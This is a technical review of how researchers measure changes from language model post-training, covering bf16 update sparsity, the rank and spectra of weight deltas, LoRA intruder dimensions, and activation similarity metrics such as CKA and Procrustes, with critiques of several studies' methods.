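"Sparsity" can also mean either the share of weights that don't change or the share of gradients that are zero, and the two can differ greatly. Miahi and Belilovsky trained five models with GRPO on mathematics for 400 steps and compared their bf16 weights between steps. About 99% of the weights were identical from one step to the next, and over 98% were still identical eight steps apart, yet about 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient at every step.

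Steps too small to change a bf16 weight either accumulate or are lost, depending on the training software. Most training keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights, which the optimizer updates and the software rounds to bf16 for each forward pass. Small steps accumulate in the master copy until the rounded value changes. Some training saves memory by updating bf16 weights directly, so rounding permanently discards small steps. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, show that this difference affects training. They trained only the last $k$ blocks of a model and found that the best learning rate falls roughly as $1/k$ with a master copy and as $1/\sqrt{k}$ without one. Their explanation relies on the conjecture that, without a master copy, the share of weights that change is proportional to the learning rate.

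Even with a master copy, the rounded weights can fall well behind. In *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, Gao and Gao (2026) trained Qwen3 1.7B at a learning rate of 0.000001. Only 0.4 to 0.5% of its bf16 weights changed per step, and the bf16 copy that generated the training responses was 50 to 150 steps behind the master copy. All six open-source reinforcement learning frameworks they examined make this bf16 copy by rounding to the nearest value.

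Per-step sparsity doesn't predict the sparsity of a whole stage. If 1% of the weights, chosen at random each time, changed at every step, fewer than 2% would still have their original value after 400 steps. In published models, 36 to 92% of the weights have kept their original value after hundreds or thousands of steps, so the same weights must be changing repeatedly or changing back. Mukherjee and colleagues followed one PRIME run through 21 saved checkpoints. The share of weights unchanged since the start fell gradually and levelled off near 80%, while about 7% of the weights changed between consecutive checkpoints. A sparsity figure should be reported with the number of steps between the two checkpoints, and ideally with the learning rate.

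### Is sparsity a property of reinforcement learning?

Mukherjee and colleagues interpret their counts as showing that reinforcement learning trains a small subnetwork and leaves the rest of the model effectively unchanged. In the PRIME run, they classify 72% of the weights as never updated, 8% as having updates that cancelled out, and 20% as the subnetwork. The result holds across algorithms and model families, and the restricted training runs support it.

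Their own controls weaken the link between sparsity and reinforcement learning itself. Running SFT on the model's own responses, keeping only the good ones, left 91.2% of the weights of Qwen2.5-Math 7B unchanged. DPO on unfamiliar data, without SFT on similar data first, left only about 7% unchanged. An explicit penalty for drifting away from the starting model had almost no effect on sparsity (69.8% with it, 68.8% without). They conclude that sparsity comes mainly from training on text that the model already finds likely. This is reasonable, but they don't report the learning rates of these runs, and a difference in learning rate would produce the same pattern.

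Zhu and colleagues think that sparsity is only the visible trace of something else. On their account, reinforcement learning makes many small updates that favour certain regions of the weight matrices, and bf16 hides most of the updates elsewhere. They begin with a bound on the size of each step. Suppose a step changes the model's output distribution by a KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) of at most $K$. Suppose also that the curvature, meaning how sharply the outputs respond to the weights, is at least $\mu$ in every direction the step uses. Then, for small $K$, the change in any weight matrix satisfies approximately

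$$\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F\le\sqrt{2K/\mu}.$$

Reinforcement learning keeps $K$ small because the model learns from its own responses and because most algorithms limit how much each update can change the model. This limit applies to each update separately, so it doesn't limit the total drift over a training stage.

Zhu and colleagues' most direct evidence for their view is that apparent sparsity largely disappeared when they raised the learning rate. If most weights had zero gradients, a higher learning rate would not have moved them. However, the paper gives neither the learning rate used nor the resulting sparsity. Zhu and colleagues also cite Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that sparsity mostly vanishes when the weights are stored in 32 bits. Miahi and Belilovsky found dense gradients, which also supports this view. I think this is enough to reject the idea that most weights receive no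 updates. Mukherjee and colleagues inferred that from saved checkpoints, where a weight that received no updates looks the same as one whose updates were too small to register.

Rounding isn't the whole explanation either. Zhu and colleagues stress that their training framework, like most others, accumulates updates in 32 bits, so small updates in the same direction would eventually add up to a visible change. At a learning rate of 0.000001, 3,000 steps in the same direction would move a weight by 0.003, about a hundred times the smallest change that would register in a weight of 0.01. If the steps went in random directions, the typical movement would be the learning rate times the square root of 3,000, or about 0.000055. That is less than twice the threshold, so a good share of weights of this size would end on their original value. This rough estimate suggests that noisy updates, which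 mostly cancel, could produce a lot of sparsity without any special subnetwork.

The restricted training runs are inconclusive, because many subsets of weights can be trained successfully. Zhu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-weight model while freezing different parts of it. Training all the weights gave an average accuracy of 57.4% on four mathematics tests, and training a random 74% of them gave 55.3%. This random subset was much larger than the subnetworks of Mukherjee and colleagues, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable. A random subset the same size as the recorded subnetwork would have been the natural control.

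Neither paper compares SFT and reinforcement learning with the same learning rate and number of steps. Miahi and Belilovsky note that reinforcement learning typically uses smaller learning rates, and their own runs became unstable at rates above about 0.000005. Until someone runs that comparison and saves the weights in 32 bits, it will be unclear how much of the difference between the two stages is due to the objective.

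### Where the changes are

To locate the changes, researchers build a mask for each weight matrix, with a 1 wherever a weight changed and a 0 elsewhere. They can compare the masks of two runs with the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of weights that changed in both runs divided by the number that changed in at least one. If two runs each change 500 weights, and 375 of those weights changed in both, the overlap is $375/625=0.6$.

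Zhu and colleagues computed this overlap for five reinforcement learning models trained from the same 1.5-billion-weight starting point with different data and algorithms. In the thirteenth block, the average overlap was between 0.55 and 0.60 for every type of matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected for unrelated masks. Mukherjee and colleagues used a one-sided version, the share of one run's changed weights that also changed in the other. Two DPO runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance. The runs therefore have a real pattern in common, but about 40% of the "subnetwork" differed between the two DPO runs even with identical data.

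The masks also show stripes. An attention part uses query, key and value matrices to read from the residual stream and an output matrix to write back to it. Changes in the query, key and value matrices form horizontal stripes, with whole rows changing in most runs, and changes in the output matrix form vertical stripes. These rows and columns correspond to the internal dimensions of the attention heads (the parallel units that make up the attention part), not to the coordinates of the residual stream. In a run that Zhu and colleagues followed over time, the same rows and columns stood out at steps 240, 720 and 1,200 while the total number of changed weights grew. They found similar stripes in Llama and Mistral models.

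They argue that the pretrained weights determine this pattern, and they tested this by altering the weights without changing the model's outputs. In layer 25 of Qwen3 4B, they multiplied the value and output matrices by matching rotations, which cancel when the layer runs. In layer 20, they also shuffled the order of the attention heads. Then they trained the altered model and compared its masks with those from an ordinary run. The overlap fell to chance level in the two altered layers and stayed high in the others.

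This is good evidence that the starting weights determine where changes appear, since neither the data nor the architecture had changed. It is weaker evidence for the explanation that training avoids the sensitive directions of the pretrained matrices. A rotation also changes which weights are small, and bf16 registers changes most easily in small weights. Zhu and colleagues found that changed weights overlap with the smallest weights more than expected by chance. The changed weights could therefore overlap between runs partly because the same small weights cross a rounding boundary each time. Comparing masks only among weights of similar magnitude would help separate the two explanations. The shuffled heads add little evidence, because moving a head to a new position breaks the match between masks even if training changes the same head in both runs.

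### Weight changes and function

Counting changed weights gives little information about what a model does. The rotation in layer 25, like reordering neurons, would by itself give the two matrices an update sparsity near zero and a large relative norm, even though the layer's output stays exactly the same.

A weight change too small for bf16 to register in most weights can also greatly change behaviour. Gao and Gao tested a model on 64 logic puzzles before and after one training step at a learning rate of 0.000001. When they ran the model in 32 bits, accuracy rose from 17% to 84%, while the bf16 copy was still at 19% after three steps. This was one experiment on a small set of puzzles. Over longer runs, a saved 32-bit master could score 12 to 50 percentage points below its own bf16 copy from the same training step, although the two differed only by rounding.

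Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sparse updates may explain why reinforcement learning seems to preserve a model's earlier abilities better than SFT does. That may be true, but counting changed weights can't establish it. A stage that leaves 90% of the weights unchanged in a 7-billion-weight model still changes 700 million of them, spread over nearly every matrix. Only 100% sparsity guarantees that a mechanism is intact, because the two models are then identical.

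## Measuring the rank and spectrum of weight changes

The singular value decomposition (SVD) can distinguish between weight deltas that have the same norm and the same number of changed entries. For example, one delta might change how a layer responds to a single input pattern, while another might slightly change its response to every pattern.

### Three ways to count directions

A weight matrix turns an input vector into an output vector. The SVD writes any matrix, here the delta, as a sum of simple parts:

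$$\Delta W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top,\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge 0.$$

Part $i$ takes the component of the input along the direction $v_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and outputs the result along the direction $u_i$. The input directions are all at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions. The list of singular values is called the spectrum. The squared singular values add up to the squared Frobenius norm, so $\sigma_i^2$ divided by that sum is part $i$'s share of the matrix's "energy". A matrix with exactly one non-zero singular value has rank one, which means its output depends on only one input direction and always lies along one output direction.

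Real deltas rarely have singular values of exactly zero, so there are several ways to count the directions that matter:

- Numerical rank is the number of singular values above a small cut-off. Common software sets the cut-off to $\sigma_1$ times the matrix's larger dimension times the relative precision of the number format.
- Stable rank is $\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F^2/\sigma_1^2$, the total energy divided by the energy of the largest part.
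- Effective rank, as Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, use it, is $\exp(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i)$ with $p_i=\sigma_i/\sum_j\sigma_j$. It equals $r$ when $r$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero. Some researchers use $\sigma_i^2$ in place of $\sigma_i$.

Suppose training makes a rank-one change of norm 1 to a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, so a typical entry moves by 0.001. Rounding then adds an independent random error of about 0.0001 to each entry. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the values for the errors alone.

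| Measure | Rank-one change plus errors | Errors alone |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical rank (32-bit cut-off) | about 975 | 1,000 |
| Effective rank, from $\sigma_i$ | about 235 | about 805 |
| Effective rank, from $\sigma_i^2$ | about 1.1 | about 605 |
| Stable rank | about 1.01 | about 250 |

The errors account for only 1% of the energy, but they raise the numerical rank to nearly the maximum. They also strongly affect the version of effective rank computed from $\sigma_i$, because a thousand tiny singular values add up to more than one large one. An effective rank is hard to interpret unless the write-up gives the formula.

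### "Full rank" after reinforcement learning

Mukherjee and colleagues measured the numerical rank of the weight changes in four models and averaged it over the matrices. The average was 99.8% of the maximum for Tülu 8B after DPO, 99.5% for Eurus 7B after PRIME, 99.4% for DeepSeekMath 7B after GRPO and 99.2% for Llama 3 8B after KTO. They conclude that the updates span almost the full space available to each matrix.

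That conclusion doesn't follow. If the errors in the example were three times larger, the numerical rank would be about 99% of the maximum, but the stable rank would still be only 1.09. Rounding in bf16 checkpoints also erases changes that are too small to register, and a rank-one matrix with scattered entries erased generally has high rank.

The spectra give better evidence. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, found the same shape in almost every layer of models trained by reinforcement learning: one large singular value, a quick drop, and then a long tail that declines almost linearly and holds nearly all the energy. Real deltas are therefore not close to rank one, and "full rank" is roughly right, although numerical rank couldn't have established it.

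Ye and colleagues argue that such a regular tail must come from training rather than noise. The shape is weak evidence for this, because the singular values of a square matrix of independent random numbers also decline almost linearly, and that decline would look the same in every layer.

### One direction can be enough

Although most of the energy is in the tail, most of the gain in reasoning scores may come from the largest singular component. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) computed the SVD of each matrix's delta, kept only that component, scaled it up to the norm of the whole delta and added it to the starting model. The resulting models reached on average 99.17% of the accuracy of the fully trained ones. For supervised fine-tuning and distillation, they had to keep many more directions.

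This percentage is a ratio of accuracies, although the abstract describes it as a share of the gain. If the starting model scored 60%, the trained model 80% and the rank-one model 79%, the ratio would be 98.75% but the share of the gain only 95%. The experiment also scales the top part up to match the full norm. If that part holds 4% of the energy, scaling makes it five times larger than it was in the trained model. Ye and colleagues say that without this step it would be too small to have an effect. The experiment therefore shows that one amplified direction is enough to reach the score, but not that the trained model relies mainly on that direction.

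Amplifying one direction can also weaken a model's other abilities. Ye and colleagues repeated the procedure on several models and measured such abilities. For a Qwen2.5 7B model trained by reinforcement learning, the SafetyBench score fell from 77.4 to 73.2, and the score on the general knowledge test MMLU fell from 74.3 to 71.2. They conclude that the tail preserves these abilities. But Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, apparently the starting model, scored 78.3 and 74.6 without any of the update, so the abilities don't depend on the tail. More likely, the amplified direction damages them, and the tail may partly compensate for this in the trained model.

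*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) reports a similar result over the course of training. Keeping a single component of the change in each weight matrix preserved nearly all of the gain on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The component's size grew almost linearly with the number of training steps. Each checkpoint has only one coefficient along this component, so it appears to be a fixed pattern of change across the whole matrix. This pattern could have full rank.

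### Training with rank-one adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a training method that freezes the original matrix and learns a low-rank addition to it:

$$W_1=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. The delta can't have a rank above $r$. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even at rank one. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of mathematics problems, tried a range of learning rates for each rank, and found the same peak performance. Larger runs with Qwen3 8B gave similar results.

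Their explanation is that reinforcement learning provides little information. If each attempt yields one bit (right or wrong), training on about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provides at most about 320,000 bits, while a rank-one adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million weights. In supervised training, where every token carries information, low-rank adapters fell behind once the dataset exceeded their capacity.

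This is compatible with high-rank deltas, because many different weight changes can produce the same behaviour. The rank of a full-training delta describes the solution that training reached, while a successful rank-one adapter shows that a much simpler solution also exists. Ye and colleagues trained rank-one adapters with GRPO and found that the adapter didn't simply rediscover the top direction of full training. The cosine similarity between the adapter and the top part of the full delta was near zero in every layer, although their output directions were closer than their input directions.

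Ye and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the dominance of rank one: the gradient from each token is a rank-one matrix. But the sum of many such matrices can have any rank, and per-token gradients are also rank-one in supervised fine-tuning. The concentration may instead develop during training. *Spectral-Driven Adaptive-Rank Optimizer for Large Language Model Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning gradients concentrate in fewer leading directions as training continues. The accumulated delta can still have a high rank, since those directions may differ from step to step.

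Whether rank matters in reinforcement learning is unsettled. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) found that raising the LoRA rank past a threshold made GRPO training collapse at moderate batch sizes. Thinking Machines tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, which might account for some of the disagreement.

### Comparing the change with the original matrix

Rank describes the weight change alone. Other spectral measures compare the change with the original weights $W_0$, whose top singular directions have the largest effect on a typical input.

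Principal angles measure how far the top directions have rotated. Let the columns of $U_{0,k}$ be the top $k$ output directions of $W_0$, and the columns of $U_{1,k}$ those of $W_1$. The cosines of the $k$ principal angles are the singular values of $U_{0,k}^\top U_{1,k}$. If all the angles are zero, the two sets span the same subspace. An angle of 90° means the new subspace contains a direction orthogonal to the old one. Using $V$ instead of $U$ gives the angles for the input directions.

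A second measure is the drift of the singular values,

$$\mathrm{NSS}=\frac{\lVert\sigma(W_1)-\sigma(W_0)\rVert_2}{\lVert\sigma(W_0)\rVert_2}.$$

If the singular values go from (5, 3, 1) to (5.1, 3, 0.9), the drift is $0.141/5.92$, or about 2.4%.

With these measures, Zhu and colleagues found that SFT in the Qwen3 8B pipeline rotated the top subspaces and shifted the singular values much more than the reinforcement learning that followed. The contrast also held for the two Qwen3 14B models with matched scores in mathematics. After reinforcement learning, the singular values were almost identical to those of the starting model. The top subspaces also rotated only slightly in models trained with DPO and SimPO, and in several agents trained on multi-step tasks.

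Some of this contrast must come from the size of the update. No singular value can move by more than the largest singular value of the delta, and Cai and colleagues found that updates from SFT and distillation were 10 to 100 times larger than those from reinforcement learning. Rescaling the deltas to the same norm before comparing them would give a fair test of whether reinforcement learning preserves the spectrum for another reason.

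For rotation, there is a bound that divides the same quantity by the gap between neighbouring singular values:

$$\lVert\sin\Theta\rVert_2\le\frac{\lVert\Delta W\rVert_2}{\sigma_k(W_0)-\sigma_{k+1}(W_0)}.$$

If the largest singular value of the delta is 0.02 and the gap is 0.1, the sine of the largest angle is at most 0.2, or about 12°. With a gap of 0.01 the bound is 2, which is uninformative because a sine never exceeds 1. Xie and Alanwar (2026) report in *The Intruder Threshold* that the bound was too loose to be useful on the spectra of real language models. A small gap also makes the measured angle unreliable, because a tiny change can swap two directions on either side of the cut at $k$, so it helps to compute the angles for several values of $k$.

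Zhu and colleagues also tested whether updates avoid the top singular directions of $W_0$. They rebuilt $W_0$ from its top $k$ singular components, marked the largest entries of the rebuilt matrix as "principal weights", and counted how many of the changed weights were among them. In reinforcement learning the overlap was lower than chance, and they call such updates off-principal. Rounding to bf16 can distort this count because it hides changes in large weights. A more direct measure is the share of the delta's energy inside the top subspaces, $\lVert U_{0,k}^\top\Delta W V_{0,k}\rVert_F^2/\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F^2$. For a random delta of size $m\times n$, the expected share is $k^2/(mn)$.

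The training experiments are stronger evidence. When Zhu and colleagues allowed reinforcement learning to change only the principal half of the weights, the model learned more slowly than in any of their other restricted runs. They also tested PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that starts from the top singular directions of $W_0$. It gave no clear gain over ordinary LoRA, and training often collapsed at higher learning rates.

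### Intruder directions

Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA often adds new directions to the top of a matrix's spectrum, which they call intruder dimensions. To count them:

1. Compute the SVD of $W_0$ and $W_1$.
2. Take the top $k$ singular vectors of $W_1$ (they used 10) and compute the cosine of each with every singular vector of $W_0$, ignoring signs.
3. Count a vector as an intruder if its highest cosine is below a threshold $\epsilon$, such as 0.5.

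In LLaMA2 7B models fine-tuned on mathematics or code, LoRA adapters produced intruders at ranks up to 256, while full fine-tuning almost never did. This is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' finding that SFT distorts the spectrum, because Shuttleworth and colleagues were comparing full SFT with LoRA, and a top vector can rotate noticeably without falling below the similarity threshold that defines an intruder.

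The definition can also produce false intruders. An equal mixture of five old top directions has a cosine of $1/\sqrt5\approx0.45$ with each of them, so at a threshold of 0.5 it counts as an intruder, even though it lies in the old top subspace. It would not count as new under principal angles with $k\ge5$.

To test whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the singular value of the top intruder in each matrix and measured the loss on text similar to the pretraining data. In a rank-256 LLaMA2 7B adapter trained on mathematics, shrinking these singular values to 30% of their original size removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. In the rank-16 adapter, the same change removed 46.5% of the forgetting but lowered accuracy by 15%. In RoBERTa, an older and smaller model, shrinking a neighbouring pretrained direction instead made forgetting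 worse, which is good evidence that the effect is specific to intruders.

Xie and Alanwar later worked out when intruders appear. A new direction becomes a separate top singular vector only once it is strong enough relative to the spectrum of $W_0$. They derived this threshold for each layer from $W_0$ alone. Across 18 adapters, the prediction was within a factor of two of the measured threshold in 82% of layers, but assigning every layer its adapter's median measured threshold would have reached 83%. Unlike the median, the formula also ranks layers and identifies which ones contain intruders. Full fine-tuning spreads its update over so many directions that none reaches the threshold.

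In their experiments, forgetting depended more on crossing the predicted threshold than on the size of the update. At matched norms, layers above the threshold caused up to 240 times more forgetting than layers below it. The number of intruders is also an incomplete measure. *VeFA* (2025) found that layers with a moderate number of intruders sometimes had a lot of update energy in those directions, while layers with many sometimes had little. The adapters in these studies came from supervised training, so the results don't show whether rank-one adapters trained by reinforcement learning also create intruders.

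### Spectra and mechanisms

A stable spectrum doesn't show that a mechanism persisted. After reinforcement learning, Zhu and colleagues' models had nearly the same singular values as before but were much better at mathematics. Conversely, weights can change a lot without changing a layer's output. The matching rotations that Zhu and colleagues applied to a layer's value and output matrices preserve both the singular values and the layer's output, but they can give the delta a high rank and rotate the top singular subspaces on one side of each matrix by a large angle.

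Spectral measures also don't account for the inputs. A rank-one delta $\sigma uv^\top$ changes the output for an activation $x$ by $\sigma(v^\top x)u$, which is zero if $x$ has no component along $v$. Computing $\lVert\Delta Wx\rVert/\lVert W_0x\rVert$ on real activations measures how large the change in output is, relative to the original output, for a given set of texts.

The experiments that scale, keep or remove singular components come closest to testing a mechanism, because they measure behaviour. Keeping only one component and checking whether the score recovers tests whether that component is sufficient. Deleting the same component from the trained model, without rescaling the others, would test whether it is necessary.

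## Comparing the geometry of activations with CKA and its relatives

Unlike comparing weights, comparing activations takes the inputs into account. The most common score is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* for networks trained from different random starting weights. Two stages of one model already share their starting coordinates, so some properties that make CKA useful for unrelated networks become weaknesses.

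### From activations to one number

CKA doesn't compare a token's activation in one model with its activation in the other. It compares the pattern of similarities between tokens. For activations $X$ and $Y$, the steps are:

1. Subtract the mean of each column, so that the average activation in each model is zero.
2. In each model, take the dot product of every pair of tokens' activations. This gives two $n\times n$ similarity matrices, $K=XX^\top$ and $L=YY^\top$. An entry is large and positive if two tokens' activations point the same way, and negative if they lie on opposite sides of the average.
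3. Multiply the matrices entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the norms of both matrices:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\lVert K\rVert_F\,\lVert L\rVert_F}=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

The result is the cosine between the two similarity matrices, treated as long vectors, and lies between 0 and 1. The second form gives the same number but uses less memory when there are more tokens than dimensions. For 8,000 tokens in Gemma 3 1B, $K$ has 64 million entries and $X^\top Y$ has 1.3 million.

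Suppose that, after centering, the earlier model places "Seattle" at (1, 0), "France" at (−1, 0) and "city" at (0, 0). The non-zero entries of $K$ are 1, 1, −1 and −1, so its norm is 2. If the later model places the same tokens at (0, 5), (0, −5) and (0, 0), every entry of $L$ is 25 times the corresponding entry of $K$, and CKA is 1. If the later model instead keeps the earlier model's positions but swaps "France" and "city", only the entry for "Seattle" with itself is non-zero in both matrices, and CKA is $1/(2\times2)=0.25$.

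CKA stays at 1 if training only rotates the activations, rescales them all by the same factor, or adds the same vector to every token. Rotation by a matrix $R$ leaves the similarity matrix unchanged because $(XR)(XR)^\top=XX^\top$, the scale factor cancels in the division, and centering removes the added vector. *POUR* (2025) gives short proofs for rotation and scale, and shows that stretching individual directions lowers the score only slightly. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) notes that high CKA between two layers of one model shows that they have similar geometry, not that one is a copy of the other.

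CKA also compresses small differences into scores near 1. According to *AttnDiff* (2026), if the relative difference between two centered similarity matrices is $\varepsilon$, CKA is at least $1 - 2\varepsilon^2$, so a 10% difference lowers the score by at most 0.02. *AttnDiff* uses this insensitivity to recognize which models descend from a common parent, since a model and its modified versions score close to 1 and unrelated families score low. The same insensitivity is a drawback when measuring what a training stage changed.

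A write-up also needs to name the CKA variant it used. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) applied different combinations of kernel, estimator and scoring method to ten pairs of synthetic datasets and got different values for the same data. One common variant treats CKA as the cosine of an angle and rescales that angle to a similarity score from 0 to 1, so a CKA of 0.99 becomes 0.91.

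### CCA, Procrustes and direct comparison

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the columns of $X$ and a weighted sum of the columns of $Y$ that correlate as strongly as possible across tokens. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until no dimensions are left. The score is the average correlation. Because the weights can take any values, the score stays the same under any invertible linear change, even one that stretches a single direction a thousandfold.

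Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure invariant to invertible linear transformations gives the same score to all full-rank activations when there are at least as many dimensions as inputs. The Seattle sentence has 8 tokens in 1,152 dimensions, so CCA would give any two models with full-rank activations a perfect similarity score on it. Two common fixes are SVCCA, which drops the low-variance directions before running CCA, and projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which gives more weight to correlations that account for more of the activations.

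The orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates one set of activations onto the other as well as possible and measures what is left:

$$d^2=\min_R\lVert Y-XR\rVert_F^2=\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*,$$

where $R$ can be any rotation or reflection and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values. If both matrices are first scaled to norm 1, then $d^2=2(1-s)$, with

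$$s=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*}{\lVert X\rVert_F\lVert Y\rVert_F}.$$

This $s$, the Procrustes similarity, also runs from 0 to 1.

Two stages of one model allow a simpler comparison with no alignment at all. For each token, compute the relative distance $\lVert y_i-x_i\rVert/\lVert x_i\rVert$ or the cosine between $x_i$ and $y_i$, and average over tokens. Laubrock's stitching results, in which the upper layers of one checkpoint could read the activations of another, are the reason to trust the shared coordinates. The measures differ in which changes they register:

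| Change to the activations | CKA | CCA | Procrustes, centered and scaled | Per-token cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate the whole space | same | same | same | changes |
| Multiply everything by 2 | same | same | same | same |
| Stretch a few directions | changes | same | changes | changes |
| Add one vector to every token | same | same | same | changes |

Per-token cosine detects the most kinds of change, but a high value can accompany a large change. Two activations of equal length with a cosine of 0.96, the lowest Chopra found before breaking the activations into sparse features, differ by a vector 28% as long as either of them. A large component shared by all tokens can also keep the cosine high. If every activation consists of a shared vector of length 10 plus a token-specific part of length 3, and training replaces the token-specific part with something orthogonal, the cosine is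 still $100/109\approx0.92$, even though everything that distinguished the tokens is gone. Subtracting the earlier model's mean activation from both sets before computing the cosine fixes this without hiding a shift between the models.

Computing the distance both with and without the Procrustes rotation separates two kinds of change. If the distance is large without the rotation but nearly vanishes with it, training rotated the space without rearranging the tokens. If the rotation hardly reduces the distance, training changed the arrangement of the tokens. A rotation in 1,152 dimensions has many free parameters, so it is safer to fit it on one set of tokens and measure the distance on another.

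### Deleting a direction

Principal component analysis splits a set of activations into uncorrelated directions, each with its own variance $\lambda_i$. Kornblith and colleagues rewrite CKA in these terms:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i^X\lambda_j^Y\langle u_i^X,u_j^Y\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_i^X)^2}\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_j^Y)^2}},$$

where $u_i$ records how strongly each token expresses direction $i$. The formula compares every direction in one model with every direction in the other and weights each comparison by both variances.

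Now suppose that the later model is the same as the earlier one except that it has lost direction $k$. All other directions match themselves perfectly, so the numerator is the sum of $\lambda_i^2$ over the surviving directions, and the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\sqrt{1-\frac{\lambda_k^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}}.$$

The same steps give $\sqrt{1-\lambda_k/\sum_i\lambda_i}$ for the Procrustes similarity, where the variances $\lambda_i$ are not squared. The example has ten directions, one with a variance of 10 and nine with a variance of 1. The CCA column shows the average over all ten directions.

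| Deleted | Share of variance lost | CKA | Procrustes similarity | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small direction | 5% | 0.995 | 0.97 | 0.9 |
| All nine small directions | 47% | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.1 |
| The large direction | 53% | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.9 |

CKA barely changes when a model loses nine directions out of ten, if those nine have little variance. If one of them separated true statements from false ones, the later model could lose that distinction entirely while CKA stayed at 0.995. CCA has the opposite fault, because it gives a direction with almost no variance as much weight as the largest one, so noise in unimportant directions can dominate the score.

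*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) derives the same difference in general, showing that CKA depends on the square of a component's variance, while Procrustes similarity depends on the variance itself. On the dataset it examined, a high Procrustes score implied a high CKA score but not the reverse. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that high CKA does imply high Procrustes similarity. Both can be right, because a CKA of exactly 1 means that the similarity matrices are proportional, so a rotation lines up the activations perfectly, but when CKA is just below 1, Procrustes similarity can still be much lower, as in the example with a CKA of 0.96 and a Procrustes similarity of 0.73.

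### How the measures did in tests

Kornblith and colleagues tested the metrics by training ten image classifiers of identical design from different random weights. For each layer of one network, they used each metric to find the most similar layer in another and checked whether it was at the same depth. CKA was right 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and between 1.4% and 15.1% for the CCA variants. The result helped make CKA the standard. But in a similar test on transformers, all the measures did reasonably well, and one CCA variant was slightly ahead of linear CKA.

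Matching layers tests whether a metric ignores differences that don't matter. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, also tested whether a metric detects differences that do. They deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, an older language model, starting with the smallest, until the distance from the original exceeded the distance between two BERTs with different random seeds. With CKA, they had to delete 97% of the components, by which point the accuracy of a sentiment probe had fallen from 80% to 63%, where chance is 50%. With Procrustes, they had to delete about 85%, which left the probe at 70%, and with PWCCA about 55%, which left it at 75%.

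The threshold is lenient for this report's purpose, since two stages of one model are normally much closer than two separately trained models, and a smaller loss would stand out. PWCCA detected changes early, but with the drawback that it placed layer 7 of one network further from layer 7 of a differently seeded network than from any other layer in the first network.

Ding and colleagues then collected many sets of models and computed, for each metric, the rank correlation between two quantities: how far a model's activations are from those of the best model, and how much worse it performs. A metric that tracked behaviour perfectly would score 1. The language results were:

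| What varied | Measure of performance | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | Sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on unusual sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
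| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Average of all six language tests | | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

Procrustes is best on average by a small margin, mainly because it never falls far behind. It tied with CKA in the vision tests. The row for fine-tuning seeds is the closest to a comparison of training stages, because all 100 models started from the same pretrained BERT, and CKA was the weakest metric there. The top two rows use probe accuracy, which shows only that information is present. The bottom two use the model's own performance on unfamiliar inputs, and no metric was very useful there.

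*System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) tested whether a similarity score can identify how a network computes. Neuroscientists often rank artificial networks by how closely their activations match brain recordings. Han and colleagues replaced the brain with a network of known design and checked whether a network of the same design scored highest. It did with CKA, but some networks of quite different design scored nearly as high.

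They also compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three targets of known type. CKA showed no significant difference between the two classes at 7 of 18 layers of one convolutional target and 7 of 24 layers of the transformer target. The classes process images with different basic operations, so their computations differ much more than one would expect between two training stages. Images of textures and noise separated the classes far less well than natural images did, but the texture and noise set had only 135 images, compared with about 3,000 in the others, which may account for part of the difference.

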